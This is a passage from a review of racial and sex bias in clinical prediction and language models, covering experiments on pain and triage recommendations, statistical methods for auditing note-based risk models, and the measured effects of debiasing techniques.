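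The most thorough test of language models' pain treatment recommendations found no disadvantage for minority patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They presented each patient as a man or woman of one of four races, either stating this or implying it with a name such as Greg Baker. The models rated the patient's pain and decided whether to recommend an opioid. The researchers then compared the responses for each patient with those for a White man with the same case.

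None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 on a ten-point scale. Under a less strict correction, applied to each model separately, six differences were significant, all of them toward higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the study, with only six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

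The choice of model mattered far more. In the clinician's cases, the share of responses recommending a high opioid dose for the White man ranged from 6 to 93 percent, depending on the model. The study did not include the largest commercial models, and it required short answers in a fixed format, so longer reasoning could produce a different result.

These experiments disagree partly because they used different tasks and labels. The Mount Sinai researchers varied income, housing and sexual orientation as well as race, and their most extreme result concerned mental health assessment. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex. They also describe a triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. This fits the earlier finding that stigmatizing wording affected treatment choices more than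 a patient's stated race did. Clinical notes contain a lot of this social information, and deleting race would leave most of it in place.

The effect of a group signal also varies between models. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 test using dental X-rays, found that Claude gave Black patients worse prognoses, while race had no effect on GPT-5.4's prognoses. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

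All these experiments test how models respond to an explicit label, a name or a short description, not to weaker clues spread through years of notes. Most also use language models that give advice directly, rather than models trained on both notes and structured records to predict a recorded outcome. Liu and colleagues' test of sentences added to notes is closer, but their mortality model used only notes.

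### Whether a model should know a patient's race

Some researchers argue that a model should respond to group membership when it is relevant. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* added descriptions of race and gender to messages from patients with HIV. The two models changed 18 and 19 percent of their predictions about what was keeping patients from taking their medication. In one model, 65 percent of the changes were to a category closely linked to stigma. The researchers consider these changes potentially appropriate because people from different groups can face different obstacles. But the rest of each message stayed the same, so the model may have relied on a stereotype to predict that a patient faced stigma.

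The statistical argument for including race is that a model without it can be miscalibrated within each group. Suppose that two groups of equal size have identical records, but 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have a disease. A model that doesn't use group membership estimates everyone's risk at 15 percent, which is too high for A and too low for B. If doctors test patients whose estimated risk is at least 18 percent, nobody in group B gets the test. A model that uses group membership estimates the risks correctly, so everyone in group B gets the test.

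This argument holds only if the recorded rates are accurate. If 20 percent of both groups had the disease but clinicians diagnosed only half of the cases in group A, the records would look exactly the same. A model that uses group membership would again give group A a risk of 10 percent. That score would be perfectly calibrated to the recorded diagnoses but only half the true risk, so patients in group A would miss a test they need.

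Group membership also lets developers correct such an error. If a separate study shows that half of group A's cases go undiagnosed, they can double that group's scores, but only if they know who belongs to it. The case for including race is therefore strongest when the outcome is well measured or when developers have independent evidence of how many cases the records miss.

The urinary infection calculator UTICalc shows how much individual recommendations can depend on whether a model uses race. Anderson and colleagues counted the recommendations that changed between the version with race and the later one without it. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. The overall rate of recommendations stayed about the same. Because the later version also has new predictors, the changes are not due to removing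 race alone.

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* isolates the effect of race better by comparing two otherwise identical neural networks, one with race and one without. Both were trained on 263,347 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, using vital signs, age and the words of the patient's main complaint. Adding race left the AUROC at 0.84 but changed the results for each group.

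| | Admitted | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Black | 28.4% | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |

Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the validation data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions and gave about 770 fewer false alarms. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy for Black patients hardly changed even though the model detected far fewer of those who were admitted. Randomly shuffling the race labels in a version of the data with groups of equal size removed nearly all of the shift in predicted probabilities, which confirms that the model was using race itself.

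One possible explanation for the lower sensitivity is that Black and Hispanic patients came to the emergency department with less serious problems, a difference the other inputs did not capture. In that case their lower scores are accurate, and the hospital could detect more admissions by lowering the threshold. Another is that staff admitted them less readily than equally ill White patients, and the model learned to do the same. The study cannot separate these explanations because its outcome is the admission decision. The researchers recommend leaving race out of models based on patients' physical condition unless developers have first tested its effect, and suggest that race may be more useful for checking a model's fairness.

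Leaving out the race field may have less effect once a model uses long notes. In the admission study, adding race changed the predictions, so the short complaints and other inputs had not fully revealed it. Nursing notes contain many more clues to a patient's race, so a model that uses them could learn to give Black patients some of the same lower scores without receiving race as an input.

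## How to audit a model that uses notes

A model may treat groups differently even if race is not one of its inputs, so it should be audited even then. An audit of a model that combines notes with structured records has four steps: comparing each group's errors with and without notes, measuring how much the notes reveal about group membership, testing whether predictions depend on that information, and screening the notes for stigmatizing language. Only the first step shows whether using notes serves patients better or worse, and the other three are meant to explain why.

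### Comparing errors with and without notes

The auditor trains three models on the same patients, one using the structured record, one using notes and one using both. The structured and combined models should differ only in the notes, because extra fields would obscure what the text contributed. All three models score the same held-out patients, including those with few notes or none. The auditor sets each model's threshold so that all three give the same number of alerts, and reports true positive rates, false positive rates and calibration for each patient group.

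Because the models score the same patients, the auditor can count the cases on which they disagree. Suppose a group has n events. The combined model alone catches b of them, and the structured model alone catches c. Then

change in true positive rate = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the earlier example of two groups with 100 events each, notes raised the number of events caught in group B from 50 to 60. If the combined model caught 14 new events and lost 4, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 2 to 18 points. An auditor who treated the two results as coming from separate sets of patients would get a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from −4 to 24, which includes zero, so the improvement would look as if it could be chance.

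The change in the gap between groups is harder to measure, because the groups contain different patients and the estimate combines the uncertainty from both. In group A, notes raised the number of events caught from 60 to 80. If the combined model gained 24 events and lost 4, the standard error for that group is 4.9 points. The gap grew by 10 points, with a standard error of √(4.1² + 4.9²) = 6.4 points and an interval from −3 to 23. With 100 events per group, an audit can therefore show that notes helped both groups, but not that they widened the gap.

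AUROC and calibration have no such simple formula, so the auditor can use a bootstrap instead, by drawing a random sample of patients with replacement, recalculating both models' results on it, and repeating this thousands of times. The auditor should sample patients rather than admissions because one patient's admissions resemble each other. Hooman and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but does not show how much the results would change with other patients.

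This comparison takes the recorded outcome as true, so it cannot detect label bias.

### How many patients a group needs

The standard error of a true positive rate depends on the number of events, not the number of patients:

standard error = √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of events)

The table applies this to the mortality test data of Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, assuming that 13.1 percent of each group died and that the model detected half the deaths.

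| Group | Patients | Expected deaths | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,282 | 299 | 3 |
| Black | 285 | 37 | 8 |
| Hispanic | 107 | 14 | 13 |
| Asian | 60 | 8 | 18 |

With only eight deaths among Asian patients, a detection rate of 50 percent has a confidence interval from about 16 to 84 percent. Even a very large improvement could fail to reach statistical significance. If the structured model detected four of the deaths and the combined model detected all eight, an exact test on the four deaths where the models differ would give a p-value of 0.125.

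The test data would need about 570 deaths among Asian patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 10-point gap between Asian and White patients, even with the White group at its present size. At the same death rate, that means about 4,350 Asian patients instead of 60. False positive rates are easier to estimate because most patients survive. With 52 Asian survivors and a false positive rate of 10 percent, the standard error is about 4 points.

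When a group is small, an auditor can include more years of data or more hospitals, or use a more common outcome. Merging small groups could hide the disparity in question. If none of these options works, the auditor can only report a wide interval and state that the data are insufficient to determine whether the group is worse off.

### Measuring what notes reveal about group membership

The auditor next measures how much more accurately a classifier predicts patients' group membership when it uses notes as well as the structured record. The auditor reports this increase, called added recoverability, for each group with a paired confidence interval.

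A classifier trained on the raw inputs shows what the risk model could learn about a patient's group. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's frozen internal vectors, shows what group information remains in those vectors. An audit needs both linear and nonlinear probes, because a linear probe can miss some of this information. For example, two numbers in a vector might each be equally likely to be +1 or −1 in both groups, but have the same sign for every patient in group A and opposite signs for every patient in group B. A logistic regression can't use them to tell the groups apart, because neither number alone differs between the groups, but a small neural network can learn to compare the signs and identify every patient's group.

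The choice of vector also matters, as Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, to write the hospital-stay section of a MIMIC-IV discharge summary from the rest of the summary. They were concerned about privacy because a hospital might store the vectors computed from its notes under looser controls than the notes themselves, and anyone with access to the vectors could try to infer patients' race.

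The researchers examined two vectors: the model's internal state at the last input token, just before it began to write, and the average of its states over all the input tokens. They trained probes on 20,000 examples and tested them on 2,500, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other patients, so guessing a patient's group would be right 20 percent of the time. No patient appeared in both sets.

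They then tried to remove race from the last-token vector with a method they call SurfaceLoRA. It leaves the original language model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, known as LoRA adapters. During training, a separate classifier tries to predict race from the chosen vector, and the adapters learn to write good summaries while making that classifier fail. The adapters minimize

summary error − λ × race classifier's error

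while the classifier minimizes its own error, and λ sets how much weight the adapters give to hiding race. The researchers saved the model at intervals and kept the version that wrote the best summaries among those whose probe accuracy was within 2.5 points of chance on validation data.

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes in percent. The "before" figures come from ordinary fine-tuning, except the one for race in the averaged vector, which comes from the model without fine-tuning. The experiment on sex used a stronger classifier during training.

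| | Chance | Last-token vector, before | Last-token vector, after | Averaged vector, before | Averaged vector, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 32 | 32 |
| Sex | 50 | 76.9 | 70.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

SurfaceLoRA reduced the accuracy of predicting race from the last-token vector to chance (95 percent interval 18.8 to 21.9), and a nonlinear probe gave a similar result, at 20.6 percent. Race remained as easy to predict from the averaged vector as before. When Liu and colleagues targeted the averaged vector instead, the lowest accuracy they reached on validation data was 30.8 percent. They suggest that the average combines weak clues from many tokens, which are harder to suppress than a signal in one place.

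The probe's accuracy on the last-token vector fell to chance, but the drop was only 2.7 points because that vector contained little information about race to begin with. Each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. After 800 more training steps, accuracy rose again to 22.7 percent. Giving more weight to hiding race did not help either. At the highest setting, the probe still reached 22.8 percent, while the summaries' overlap with the clinicians' own text fell by half.

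Hiding race in a vector did not prevent a classifier from identifying it from the summaries the model generated. The classifier was correct 29.9 percent of the time, almost the same as for summaries by clinicians (29.8 percent). Fewer than 1 percent of the generated summaries named a racial group, so the clues must be mostly in the medical content.

An auditor of a combined model should probe both the vector that the text encoder passes to the fusion step and the vector that the fusion step produces. The accuracy figures from Liu and colleagues do not carry over to combined models, because the study used no structured record and so did not measure how much notes add to what can be recovered from structured data alone. Their accuracy among five groups is also not comparable with the AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83 for telling Black from White patients in redacted nursing notes.

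A second 2026 study found less cause for concern, but its test was too weak to be very reassuring. In *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) present Record2Vec, a system intended to let a model built at one hospital work at another. It uses a language model to summarize 48 hours of intensive care measurements in prose, then converts the summary into a vector. Using data from three sources, including MIMIC-IV, the researchers found that the vectors revealed no more about patients' age or sex than other ways of encoding the same measurements.

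For sex, however, the probes predicted the same answer for every patient, whichever encoding they used. The more likely explanation is that the probes failed, though Ji and colleagues conclude that the encodings held almost no information about sex. Routine blood tests such as haemoglobin and creatinine differ on average between men and women, and other researchers have predicted sex from the internal vectors of models trained on intensive care measurements. An AUROC would have shown whether the probes still ranked men and women differently. The study also did not test race, and its text was generated from numbers, so it contains none of the clinicians' wording that makes notes a concern.

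### Testing whether predictions use the signal

A model may encode information about race without using it in its predictions. One way to check whether the model uses it is to remove the parts of a vector that help predict both race and the clinical outcome, and see what changes. Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, using 3.5 million pathology reports from six US cancer registries. A neural network turned each report into a vector of 400 numbers. One model used these vectors to predict which of 70 sites in the body the cancer had started in, and another used them to predict the patient's race. Twelve of the 400 numbers ranked among the 50 most important for both models.

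The researchers removed those 12 numbers and retrained the site model. Accuracy barely changed, and the F1 score moved by at most 1.1 points for White, Black and Asian patients. The score rose by 2.1 points for Native American patients and fell by 6.5 points for patients recorded as "other", a group with about 1,100 reports in the test. Shivanna and colleagues describe the exercise as a stress test of one pathway, not proof that the model is fair.

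They also call the overlap between the models minimal, which is debatable. Two random selections of 50 numbers out of 400 would share about six, and these shared 12, roughly twice as many. Those 12 numbers accounted for 40 percent of the importance scores in the site model, though only 6 percent in the race model. The race model is a poor guide in any case, because it was right 84 percent of the time and 84 percent of the reports came from White patients. Always answering "White" would have been as accurate overall.

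Retraining also makes unchanged results hard to interpret. If race is spread across the whole vector, as the researchers believe, the retrained site model can get the same information from the remaining 388 numbers. Unchanged results may then mean either that the model never used race or that it still does. An auditor who prunes a vector should check whether race has become harder to predict from the remaining numbers.

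Auditors can test the prediction directly with counterfactual edits, changing only the group stated in a note and comparing the scores. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, added "African-American" or "white" to summaries of hospital stays and asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model whether the notes contained evidence of a given condition. The edit had a statistically significant effect in every test. The shift towards "yes" for Black patients would move a probability of 50 percent to 62 percent for uterine fibroids and to 54 percent for cocaine abuse. In separate cases about pain medication, the smaller model slightly favoured Black patients and the larger one White patients.

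The effect of these edits should be compared with the effect of harmless rewording, since language models also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. The edits also test an unusual input, because only 4.3 percent of the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace used to find signals of race mentioned race. A model could pass the test and still respond to weaker clues to race, so an auditor should also swap phrases such as "husband" and "family members" where the medical meaning stays the same.

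Attribution scores work in the other direction, starting from the prediction and dividing it among the inputs. For a logistic regression on structured fields and word counts, the division between groups is exact:

gap in average log-odds = Σ w_j × (x̄_jA − x̄_jB)

where w_j is the weight of input j, and x̄_jA and x̄_jB are its averages in groups A and B. A word with a weight of 0.5 that appears in 22 percent of one group's notes and 14 percent of the other's adds 0.04 to the gap. The auditor can add up the terms for words and for structured fields separately, and so see how much of the gap passes through the notes. When a word and a diagnosis code carry the same fact, though, the split between them is partly arbitrary. For neural networks, attribution methods give only approximations. No attribution score can determine whether "sickle" raised a patient's risk as a sign of disease or as a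 marker of race.

### Changing the model's internal state

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one text into its processing of another. If the output changes, the copied part affects the output. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used it on OLMo-7B, an open language model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. When they asked the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94 percent of the time. They then copied the internal state at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", doubled its values, and inserted it at the name of the disease in one middle layer. With this change, the model described a man every time.

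Race was harder to locate. Patching a single layer had less effect, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. This suggests that OLMo-7B stores race less compactly than sex.

Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to assign a race to 1,000 female patients with anxiety whose hospital summaries did not mention depression. The model judged Black patients to be at risk of depression more often than White patients, by 8.25 percentage points. Stating the patient's race in words produced a gap of 4.3 points. The 8.25 is an average over four ways of asking the question, with a spread of 5.8 points, and the 4.3 comes from a single wording, so the comparison doesn't establish that patching exposes a hidden bias twice as large as the visible one. Doubling the inserted values may also push the model into a state that no real note would produce.

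Sparse autoencoders are meant to make a model's internal states readable by expressing each state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Ahsan and Wallace looked for the feature in Gemma 2 that best separated Black from White patients' discharge summaries in MIMIC-III. In the larger model, that feature had an AUROC of 0.72. It activated on "African American" and on conditions more common in Black patients, but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

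The researchers then amplified the feature while the model judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Amplifying features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so an auditor cannot rely on a language model's stated reasons to find out whether race affected its answer.

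The size of the effect is less informative, because the researchers chose how strongly to amplify the feature partly by looking for a high share of "yes" answers. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and clashes with police, so amplifying it may have suggested violence to the model directly rather than through race.

In more realistic tasks, switching off race features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9 percent, although editing the patient's stated race had shifted the same answers. Race must therefore affect the answers partly in ways that those features do not capture. A large effect from changing a feature shows that the model can use it, but race may still influence the answers when the effect is small.

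All these experiments used language models that answer questions about text. An auditor could apply the same idea to a combined model at the fusion step. The auditor would shift the note vector by the average difference between two groups' note vectors, leave the structured record unchanged, and measure how far the risk score moves. Part of the difference between the groups' vectors reflects illness, so the auditor should first match the groups on diagnosis and severity. The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, which a hospital that buys a closed product may not have.

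### Screening the notes for stigmatizing language

A hospital needs software to find stigmatizing language because its staff cannot read millions of notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) compared detectors on 5,043 labelled sentences from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. A language model fine-tuned on 3,543 of the sentences did best, with an F1 score of 0.93. Llama 3 reached 0.90 with instructions and 32 labelled examples, and Gemma 2 reached 0.86 with instructions alone.

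Those scores partly reflect how the dataset was built. Every sentence contained a word from a list of suspect terms, and annotators had judged 64 percent of the sentences stigmatizing. A detector that flagged every sentence would have an F1 score of 0.78, higher than some of the simpler methods achieved. The fine-tuned model's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the neutral sentences. If only 10 percent of the sentences with a listed word were stigmatizing in another hospital's notes, nearly half of the model's flags would be wrong at the same error rates. The detectors were also not tested on judgemental remarks that contain no listed word.

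A detector can itself work better for some groups than for others. If it flags a share f of sentences, catches a share t of the stigmatizing ones and wrongly flags a share u of the rest, the true share of stigmatizing sentences is

(f − u) / (t − u)

Suppose a detector flags 12 percent of sentences about Black patients and 9 percent of sentences about White patients. If in both groups it flags 90 percent of the sentences it should (t) and 5 percent of those it shouldn't (u), the true shares are 8.2 and 4.7 percent. But if u is 8 percent for Black patients, their true share is 4.9 percent, and the difference between the groups nearly disappears.

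Chen and colleagues checked their detectors of stigmatizing language by sex, age and race, and found larger gaps between groups for the fine-tuned models than for the prompted ones. The evidence for Asian patients is limited because the dataset has only 69 stigmatizing sentences about them, so the 30 percent of sentences not used for training would contain about 21. If a detector catches 90 percent, the standard error with 21 sentences is 6.5 points. The researchers summarized each attribute by its largest gap, and the smallest group is the most likely to have the largest gap by chance.

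Even a perfect detector would show only where the language appears. To learn whether the language affects predictions, the auditor has to reword the flagged sentences without changing their facts and score the patients again.

### Missing and wrong race labels

Every comparison between groups depends on the recorded labels. Let e_A be the share of patients recorded in group A who belong to group B, and e_B the reverse. If these mistakes are unrelated to how well the model works for a patient, then

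recorded gap = true gap × (1 − e_A − e_B)

If 10 percent of the patients recorded in each of two groups belong to the other, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. Recording errors distort results most for small groups. If a hospital wrongly recorded 1 percent of the 2,282 White patients in the mortality test as Asian, those 23 people would join the 60 Asian patients and make up 28 percent of the recorded group. The measured gap between Asian and White patients would shrink by more than a quarter. For true positive rates, the relevant error shares are those among patients who had the event.

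Auditors often drop patients whose race is unknown, as Liu and colleagues did because the category is ambiguous. That is reasonable for training a probe, but an audit of errors should keep these patients as a separate group. Staff may be less able to ask about race when patients arrive unconscious or speak little English, and a model may work worse for these patients. In the pathology data, 32,473 reports came from patients of unknown race, more than from Native American and Pacific Islander patients combined.

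Inferring the missing labels from notes makes the audit circular. The labelling software tends to assign patients to a group when their notes are typical of it, and the same words may also change the risk model's predictions for those patients. The labelling errors are then related to the model's predictions, so the formula above no longer applies. A safer method is to ask a random sample of patients how they identify and use their answers to estimate the error rates in the hospital's records.

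### How often researchers report fairness, and what US rules require

Few developers publish an audit of this kind. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 widely cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, found through searches from November 2023. Some papers compared AUROCs between groups, but none used a fairness measure such as equalized odds. The review covered only two diseases and selected papers by citations and journal, so practice may differ elsewhere. It may also have changed since the searches.

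Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and a lack of clear guidance. Of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity, 18 studied populations in which one group was the majority. An audit can still be possible in such a population. One of the studies had more than 9 million patient records, and groups other than White made up less than 15 percent of them, which could still be more than a million people.

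A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (45 CFR 92.210) prohibits health programmes that receive federal funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", which include prediction models. Since May 2025, it has also required these programmes to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule sets no fairness measure, sample size or acceptable gap between patient groups, and it does not require hospitals to publish what they find.

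The duty to identify tools is easier to apply to a race column than to a clinical note. Most notes state the patient's age and sex, so a model that uses notes arguably has inputs that measure both. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that could infer race only from words such as "reddened". The ban on discrimination applies in either case, so a hospital that checks only its list of input fields could miss a discriminatory tool.

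## Ways to reduce the disparities, and how well they work

To reduce disparities, developers can change the notes and fields a model receives, the vectors it computes from them, how it combines them, or the alerts it gives. Any of these changes can narrow a gap between groups just by making predictions worse for the better-served group. The changes can also remove medical facts along with signals of race or sex. Both problems appear in the published tests.

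### Editing the notes

Deleting explicit mentions of race does little, since the Boston nursing notes still separated Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83 afterwards. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, went further and deleted the words whose use differed most between women's and men's notes. They ranked words by frequency in each set of notes and gave each word a score proportional to

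|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α+1))

where r₁ and r₂ are the word's two ranks and α is a setting. With α = 1, a word ranked 10th in one set and 100th in the other scores 0.3, while a word ranked 1,000th and 10,000th scores 0.03. The method deletes the highest-scoring words until they account for a chosen share of the total difference.

Classifiers still recognised health conditions almost as well after light to moderate trimming. Heavier trimming made many documents much shorter. High-scoring words included "she", "husband" and "daughter", but also "hysterectomy", which is part of a patient's medical history. The main tests measured the loss of accuracy from trimming, so they don't show whether errors became more equal between women and men.

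Deleting stigmatizing words can also remove useful information. Liu and colleagues, who tested this on mortality prediction, suggest that such words might predict death because clinicians who write dismissively about patients may also treat them worse. If so, deleting the words would make the model less accurate and hide an effect of poor care. In their experiments, the deletions improved predictions more for Black patients than for White patients when the researchers retrained the model, but had little effect when they did not retrain it.

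In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) edited notes to correct a model that missed more girls than boys with anxiety. They used notes from a children's hospital in Cincinnati and trained a separate model for each of five ages between 5 and 15. They matched each child who later received an anxiety diagnosis with a child of the same age and sex who had not.

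The researchers tried two edits to the training notes. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral words slightly widened the gap in missed cases. Deleting the 20 percent of sentences with the lowest average TF-IDF weights cut the gap by 27 percent, by their calculation. The table averages their results for the second edit over the five ages.

| | Boys, before | Boys, after | Girls, before | Girls, after |
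|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed | 36% | 36% | 45% | 42% |
| False alarms | 37% | 44% | 36% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy rose slightly for girls, but it became equal mainly because it fell for boys. At age 5, the gap in missed cases shrank from 13 percentage points to 2 because the model missed 34 percent of boys with anxiety instead of 24 percent. At age 15, it missed fewer cases in both sexes but gave more false alarms. At age 10, the gap grew from 8 points to 14.

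Some of these changes may be due to retraining rather than to the choice of sentences. When the researchers deleted sentences at random, the model missed 44 percent of 12-year-old boys with anxiety, up from 28 percent. They suggest that the disparity arose partly because boys' notes were about 500 words longer. But the model read only the first 1,000 tokens, about 730 words for either sex, so any difference must come from the content of those words.

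### Leaving out demographic fields or raw text

Developers can also drop fields such as race, age and insurance. Hooman and colleagues found smaller disparities without these fields than in a model that averaged the vectors from all its inputs. The AUROC was also lower without them, at 0.90 instead of 0.93 for death and 0.78 instead of 0.83 for ventilation.

Dropping the fields can help even when notes still reveal group membership, because notes reveal it less reliably. In the earlier derivation for biased treatment, a model that was given each patient's race reproduced the whole bias, while one that inferred race from notes reproduced about a third of it. However, dropping age removes useful medical information, because age strongly predicts death for biological reasons, while dropping insurance type probably does not.

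Giving the model only selected medical concepts from the notes removes wording such as "demanding" or "poor historian." Illnesses that are more common in one group can still affect its predictions, and developers usually want to keep that information. Hooman and colleagues propose extracting information from notes into structured fields but did not test this.

In the study of ward patients in Chicago and Wisconsin, adding concepts extracted from notes to the structured record barely improved predictions. Extraction software also missed more of the symptoms recorded in Asian patients' notes than in White patients' notes, so using it could introduce a new disparity. A fair test would compare a model that uses raw notes with one that uses concepts from the same notes, and report missed cases and false alarms for each patient group.

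### Removing group directions from word vectors

Older text models give each word one fixed vector. Debiasing these vectors assumes that differences between words such as "he" and "she" lie along a few directions, which developers can remove from other words. If b₁ to b_n are perpendicular directions of length 1, the part of a word's vector w that lies along them is

w_B = Σ ⟨w, b_i⟩ b_i

where ⟨w, b_i⟩ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The debiased vector is

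w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

Dividing by the length ‖w − w_B‖ gives the new vector, w′, a length of 1. For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and the only group direction is (1, 0), then w_B is (0.6, 0) and w′ is (0, 1). Another step moves the group words, such as "man" and "woman", so that each neutral word is equally far from both.

Chen and colleagues, whose model combined MIMIC-III notes with clinical measurements, defined the gender directions with word pairs such as "son" and "daughter", and the race directions with sets such as "black", "caucasian", "asian" and "hispanics". Some of these words have other meanings in a hospital, as in "white count" or "black stool", so the directions may not represent race alone. They also used the race directions when they compared patients by insurance type, because they considered race and income related.

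The table gives the AUROC before and after debiasing. The figures for the 25 conditions are averages over tasks in which the model identified illnesses from the whole stay.

| Task | Inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Notes | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| Death in hospital | Notes and measurements | 0.886 | 0.870 |
| 25 conditions | Notes | 0.771 | 0.831 |
| 25 conditions | Notes and measurements | 0.829 | 0.854 |

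For predictions of disorders of lipid metabolism, debiasing narrowed the racial gaps in true positive and true negative rates and raised the AUROC. For predictions of death, it slightly widened the gap in true positive rates between insurance groups but narrowed the gap in true negative rates.

Removing a few directions adds no information, so a rise of 0.06 is surprising. Differences between training runs might explain part of it. The same results table lists a text model whose AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.331, far below chance, while its AUPRC rose, so at least one entry is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues caution that the improvement was inconsistent and needs more investigation.

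Even if the projection works as intended, it removes only information along the chosen directions. There is no reason to expect "reddened" or "kosher" to lie there, and a model can still learn that these words go with certain outcomes. Developers also can't apply the method directly to BERT and later language models, whose word vectors change with the context.

### Training a model to hide group membership

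Adversarial training, the method SurfaceLoRA uses, can also be applied to the vector that represents the whole patient. The main model learns to predict the outcome while preventing a second classifier, the adversary, from identifying the patient's group.

In Hooman and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training kept the AUROC for predicting death at 0.93, but its equalized odds gap was 9.91 percent, compared with 6.91 percent for plain averaging. For predicting ventilation, the gaps were 15.70 and 6.93 percent.

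Adversarial training may fail to equalize odds because the adversary was badly trained. Sampath and colleagues rejected the method in *Fairness at Every Intersection* partly because developers often can't fully optimize the adversary. But even a fully optimized adversary would not produce equalized odds if the event is more common in one group. When a vector contains no information about group membership, every group has the same distribution of scores and the same alert rate at any threshold. This is demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when event rates differ. Hiding race therefore suits a developer who believes that bias produced the recorded difference in outcomes, but it is a poor way to equalize missed deaths if death rates really differ.

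Training can instead concentrate on the groups with the worst results. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025) took this approach with models that write medical text. The approach reduced disparities by more than 30 percent and typically changed overall accuracy by less than 2 percent. Because overall accuracy changed so little, the biggest groups probably did not lose much accuracy. Whether the method works as well for risk prediction is unknown.

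### Training on synthetic patients with changed demographics

In *FairEHR-CLP*, Wang, Pillai and colleagues (2024) tried to keep demographic fields as inputs while reducing the bias they introduce. They made a synthetic counterpart for every training patient, with similar health but a different sex, race, ethnicity, age group and insurance type. For example, the counterpart of a 55-year-old White man with diabetes might be a 60-year-old Black woman with diabetes. A generative neural network produced the counterpart's vital signs and laboratory values, and the language model Llama 2 paraphrased the notes.

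Contrastive learning then pulls the vectors of the real and synthetic patients together and pushes other patients away. For patient k, the main part of the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(sim(e_k, e_k′) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(e_k, e_j′) / τ) ]

where e_k is the real patient's vector, e_k′ is the counterpart's, sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar patients. The sum covers the synthetic records of other patients in the same training batch. The full model minimizes

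α × contrastive loss + (1 − α) × prediction error

and the researchers found that α = 0.6 gave the best compromise. They also added a gate that learns how much of each number in the patient's vector to pass on.

The method was tested on surgical patients aged 50 or over at Stanford and in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The predicted outcomes were delirium, opioid use disorder and readmission within 30 days. The table averages the results over the nine combinations of dataset and outcome and gives disparities in percent.

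| Method | AUROC | Equalized odds gap | EDDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a general text encoder | 0.873 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial training | 0.827 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Demographic fields dropped | 0.837 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.885 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

FairEHR-CLP had the best average accuracy, but dropping the demographic fields gave a smaller equalized odds gap in all nine combinations and an equal or smaller EDDI.

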